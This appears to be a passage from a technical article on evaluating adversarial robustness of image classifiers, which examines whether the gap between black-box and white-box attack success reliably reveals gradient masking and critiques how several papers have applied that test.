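| ImageNet Inception v3, ensemble training with three fixed models | 43.3% (Step-LL) | 33.4% | −9.9 | Almost no robustness to multi-step attacks |
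| ImageNet Inception v3, undefended | 69.6% (Step-LL) | 51.2% | −18.4 | 99.3% errors under a 20-step attack |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 54.2% (PGD) | 35.8% | −18.4 | 56.0% errors under AutoAttack on a similar network |
| ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 72.1% (PGD) | 53.3% | −18.8 | 99.4% errors under longer PGD on a related model |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM-trained | 100% (PGD) | 73.2% | −26.8 | PGD had already broken every image |

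All four gaps above 10 points came from networks whose gradients misled the white-box attack. Only thermometer encoding obfuscates gradients in the strict sense, by design, while the other three networks learned to mask them. The size of the gap doesn't show which cause produced it. Gaps of up to about 4 points occurred on an undefended network and on digit networks that held up well under stronger attacks. However, 10 points is not a tested threshold, because there are only a handful of cases and researchers are more likely to re-examine a defense that looks suspicious.

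The size of the gap is a poor guide to how much of the robustness is false. Thermometer encoding's gap was only 13 points, but later attacks removed more than 70 points of its claimed accuracy. An undefended Inception v3 and a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network both had a gap of −18.4, although the Inception network had no robustness to multi-step attacks and the PGD-trained network is among the best-tested defenses.

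### The argument from a small or negative gap

Someone who wants to defend adversarial training against the charge of gradient masking can argue as follows:

1. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the best white-box attack succeeds at least as often.
2. Masked gradients hinder attacks that follow them but not attacks that don't, so masking should raise black-box success above white-box success.
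3. An imperfect model has real adversarial examples, and some of them transfer, so some black-box success is normal.
4. If black-box attacks do worse than white-box attacks, or only slightly better, they therefore give no sign of masking.

The first step is true by definition, but only of the best possible attacks. The third fits the results on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network.

The second step is the weak one. Athalye and colleagues wrote only that black-box attacks "often" do better when a defense obfuscates gradients. A transfer attack from a badly chosen source model may find few errors on any model, and the same masking can hinder a query attack, as it did when ZOO was used against thermometer encoding.

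A little algebra shows how much depends on the black-box attack. Let $s^*$ be the success rate of the best possible attack within the budget. Then

$$s_{\text{black}} - s_{\text{white}} = (s^* - s_{\text{white}}) - (s^* - s_{\text{black}}).$$

The gap is the white-box attack's shortfall minus the black-box attack's. Neither shortfall can be negative, so a gap of +14 points means the white-box attack missed at least 14 points of errors. A gap of −14 points means only that the black-box attack missed 14 points more than the white-box attack, and doesn't show whether the white-box attack missed any.

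On the CIFAR-10 contest network, AutoAttack found 56.0% errors, PGD 53.0% and the best transfer attack 36.6%, so the transfer attack missed at least 19.4 points of errors. If gradient masking had hidden another 15 points from PGD, PGD would have found 38.0%, and the transfer attack's gap over PGD would still have been negative, at −1.4 points. A tester relying on these two attacks would have reported 62% robust accuracy when the true figure was at most 44%. Square Attack, which found 46.9% errors on this network, would have exposed the problem with a gap of +8.9 points.

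The fourth step, that a small or negative gap gives no sign of masking, therefore holds as worded. Such a gap does not prove that masking is absent or that the reported robust accuracy is correct. A negative gap can rule out more masking when the black-box attack is stronger.

### Sampling error in the 0.4-point gap

The smallest gap in the table could in principle be due to chance. It comes from the digit network that Papernot and colleagues trained and attacked at 0.3. They used all 10,000 MNIST test images in their attacks on commercial services but did not say how many they used in this experiment. They probably also used 10,000 here, since a rate of 0.91% cannot come from 1,000 images. If so, white-box FGSM caused 91 errors and the black-box attack caused 131.

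If the two sets of errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0091 \times 0.9909 + 0.0131 \times 0.9869}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0015,$$

or 0.15 points. A 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 0.1 to 0.7 points. In fact both attacks started from the same images, so the standard error depends on how far their errors overlapped. It is 0.06 points if every white-box error was also a black-box error, and 0.15 if none was. In either case the gap is more than 2.5 standard errors from zero, so it is statistically significant.

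But the difference has little practical significance. Tramèr and colleagues trained three convolutional digit networks on FGSM examples at the same budget, and these misclassified 0.8% to 1.0% of unaltered images. If Papernot and colleagues' network was similar, about 80 to 100 of the errors in each count would have occurred without an attack. The black-box attack would then have caused 30 to 50 errors in 10,000 images, and white-box FGSM at most about ten.

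The standard error also covers only the choice of test images, and the choice of source model can matter far more. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one FGSM-trained digit network from five source models, and its error rate ranged from 9.8% to 29.3%. This 19.5-point spread is more than a hundred times the 0.15-point standard error. Papernot and colleagues' +0.4 is therefore precise for the one substitute they used, but it is of almost no use for estimating what a better substitute would have achieved.

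A larger gap can be less certain if it is measured on fewer images. The query attack that beat PGD by 0.8 points on a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was tested on 1,000 images. If the sampling errors for the two attacks were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

### The choice of white-box attack

The choice of attack alone can determine the sign of the gap, even when the tester uses the same attack for the white-box and black-box tests. Tramèr and colleagues' results for two ImageNet models with single-step training show this. R+Step-LL is Step-LL preceded by a random step.

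| Model | Attack on both sides | White-box error | Best transfer error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Step-LL | 26.6% | 36.3% | +9.7 |
| Inception v3 | R+Step-LL | 64.8% | 34.0% | −30.8 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Step-LL | 21.4% | 31.0% | +9.6 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | R+Step-LL | 37.5% | 26.9% | −10.6 |

The random step strengthens the white-box attack and makes the examples transfer less well. Both effects lower the gap, even though the models and their masking are the same in each pair of rows.

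Stronger white-box attacks can also produce different error rates, which changes the gap. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) reports results for a network trained on perturbations that imitate the style and content of images from other classes. On CIFAR-10, the network's error rate was 19.3% under 20-step PGD, 21.8% under 1,000-step PGD and 28.2% under an attack with a different loss function. A transfer attack that caused a 25% error rate would have a gap of +5.7 points against the 20-step attack and −3.2 points against the attack with the different loss function.

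The gap to the strongest available white-box attack matters most for estimating robust accuracy, but gaps to weaker attacks are still useful for diagnosis. A positive gap for a single-step attack and a negative one for PGD suggest that the misleading gradients lie close to the image, as they did in Inception v3.

### Combining attacks image by image

Even a gap measured against a strong attack is a difference between two averages, so it may not reveal images that only the transfer attack breaks. Suppose a tester runs PGD and a transfer attack on two models, using the same ten images.

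| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Images that PGD breaks | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Images that transfer breaks | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 6, 7 |
| Gap (points) | −20 | −20 |
| Accuracy under the stronger attack | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy under both attacks combined | 50% | 30% |

The averages are identical, and both gaps look reassuring. But in model B, PGD missed the errors on images 6 and 7.

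Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each image. Let $c(a, x)$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Many papers report the left-hand side of this inequality, when they should report the right:

$$\min_{a}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; c(a, x) \;\;\ge\;\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; \min_{a}\; c(a, x).$$

On real networks, the two bounds can be far apart. Mądry and colleagues' averages for CIFAR-10 are compatible with a combined accuracy of 45.8% if PGD found every error that transfer found, or as low as 22.7% if the two attacks added errors on entirely different images. AutoAttack's later result on a similar network suggests that the true value is near the top of this range, which the averages alone could not have shown.

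Combining attacks cannot exaggerate the number of errors a deterministic model makes, because each error comes with a perturbation that anyone can check. But a randomized model might misclassify an image once by chance. When testing two randomized defenses, Athalye and colleagues therefore also applied a stricter standard, counting an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

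### The "mixture" reading

A rival view is that partial black-box weakness is a sign of partial masking. In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) consider it a strong indication of obfuscated gradients when black-box attacks succeed but white-box attacks fail. If white-box accuracy is high and black-box accuracy is only "fair," they infer a mixture of obfuscated gradients and real improvement. They give no threshold for "fair" and no experiment to support the inference.

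A model can combine gradient masking with real robustness. Single-step training, for example, gave Inception v3 misleading gradients but also some real protection against transferred attacks. Partial black-box weakness alone cannot establish such a mixture, because a model with perfectly useful gradients can show it too. Masking would show up as errors that the white-box attack misses, so those errors are the evidence to look for, not the black-box success rate. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, white-box accuracy was lower than black-box accuracy, the reverse of the pattern Bender and colleagues describe.

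Stronger attacks can roughly separate real robustness from masking. They remove accuracy that was never real, and what remains is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training lost almost all of its claimed accuracy. The CIFAR-10 contest network lost only 3 of 47 points to AutoAttack, and some of that loss was probably due to PGD's limited number of steps and restarts rather than masking.

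The remaining accuracy may still not reflect real robustness. Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit with a similar one produced by a generative network. They found adversarial examples that the network could produce, so a perfect version of the defense would have passed them to the classifier unchanged. The actual defense altered them because its search for a replacement is imperfect. A second attack succeeded only 45% of the time. Its failures may come from flaws in the search that a better attack could work around, rather than from robustness.

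### How papers use the rule

A negative gap suggests at most that the white-box measurement is sound, and a sound measurement can show that a model has no robustness at all. The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network, for example, had the most negative gap in the first table because PGD fooled it on every image. The usual mistake in applying the rule is to conclude that a model is robust because the test found no masking. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* warns that even papers that try to follow the published guidelines can evaluate robustness poorly.

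In *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained networks to keep the internal features of different classes far apart, and combined this with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their network was 46.7% accurate under white-box PGD and 88.8% on PGD examples from an undefended network, a gap of −42.1 points. From results like these, they concluded that the defense "does not obfuscate gradients."

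That claim is too strong because both attacks were weak. Undefended networks are poor sources for attacks on adversarially trained ones, and in the paper's transfer test a PGD-trained source lowered accuracy to 71.7%. The white-box attack started at a random point and took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. A pixel that started at one edge of its allowed range could not reach the other, which would take twenty steps. The gap shows that a limited white-box attack beat an even more limited transfer attack. Mustafa and colleagues also checked that iterative attacks beat FGSM and that larger budgets lowered accuracy, but neither check shows that PGD came close to the worst case.

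Their transfer test also included Mądry and colleagues' defense, which had a gap of only −6.1 points. The defense was 52.7% accurate on PGD examples from an undefended network, compared with about 86% in Mądry and colleagues' own experiments. Comparing gaps across papers is unwise when results for the same defense differ this much.

*Interpolated Adversarial Training* (Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2019) drew the same conclusion from better evidence. To recover some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training, they trained networks on blends of pairs of unaltered images and pairs of adversarial ones. All the sources in their transfer test were adversarially trained networks with the same architecture as the target. They also found that increasing PGD from 100 steps to as many as 1,000 raised the error rate by less than 0.2 points, and that with very large perturbation budgets the attack succeeded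 on every image. The transfer test alone would not have justified their claim that the method avoids gradient obfuscation, but the tests together make it fairly convincing.

Their figures also show why no single gap size can serve as a cutoff. The table gives results for one of their networks at three budgets.

| Budget | White-box error | Best transfer error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 25.6% | 18.1% | −7.5 |
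| 5/255 | 45.0% | 28.9% | −16.2 |
| 10/255 | 78.5% | 51.4% | −27.1 |

The gap more than tripled for the same network. At a small budget, neither attack can lower accuracy much, so the gap is bound to be small.

*Fluently Lying* applied the rule in 2026 to an object detector built from spiking neurons, which communicate through brief pulses. The detector was not adversarially trained. Ten-step PGD cut its accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042, while a stronger 100-step attack cut it only to 0.056. Masking can cause a stronger attack to do less damage, but *Fluently Lying* rejects that explanation, partly because perturbations transferred from other detectors were "inert."

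An inert attack is almost useless for detecting masking. It has the largest possible shortfall, so the gap would have been negative even if masking had hidden most of the errors. The paper acknowledges that it did not try query attacks. A better argument against masking is that PGD had already eliminated 92% of the detector's accuracy, which left few errors to hide. The odd result may simply have occurred because both attacks tried to lower the detector's confidence rather than its accuracy. The stronger attack did remove far more detections.
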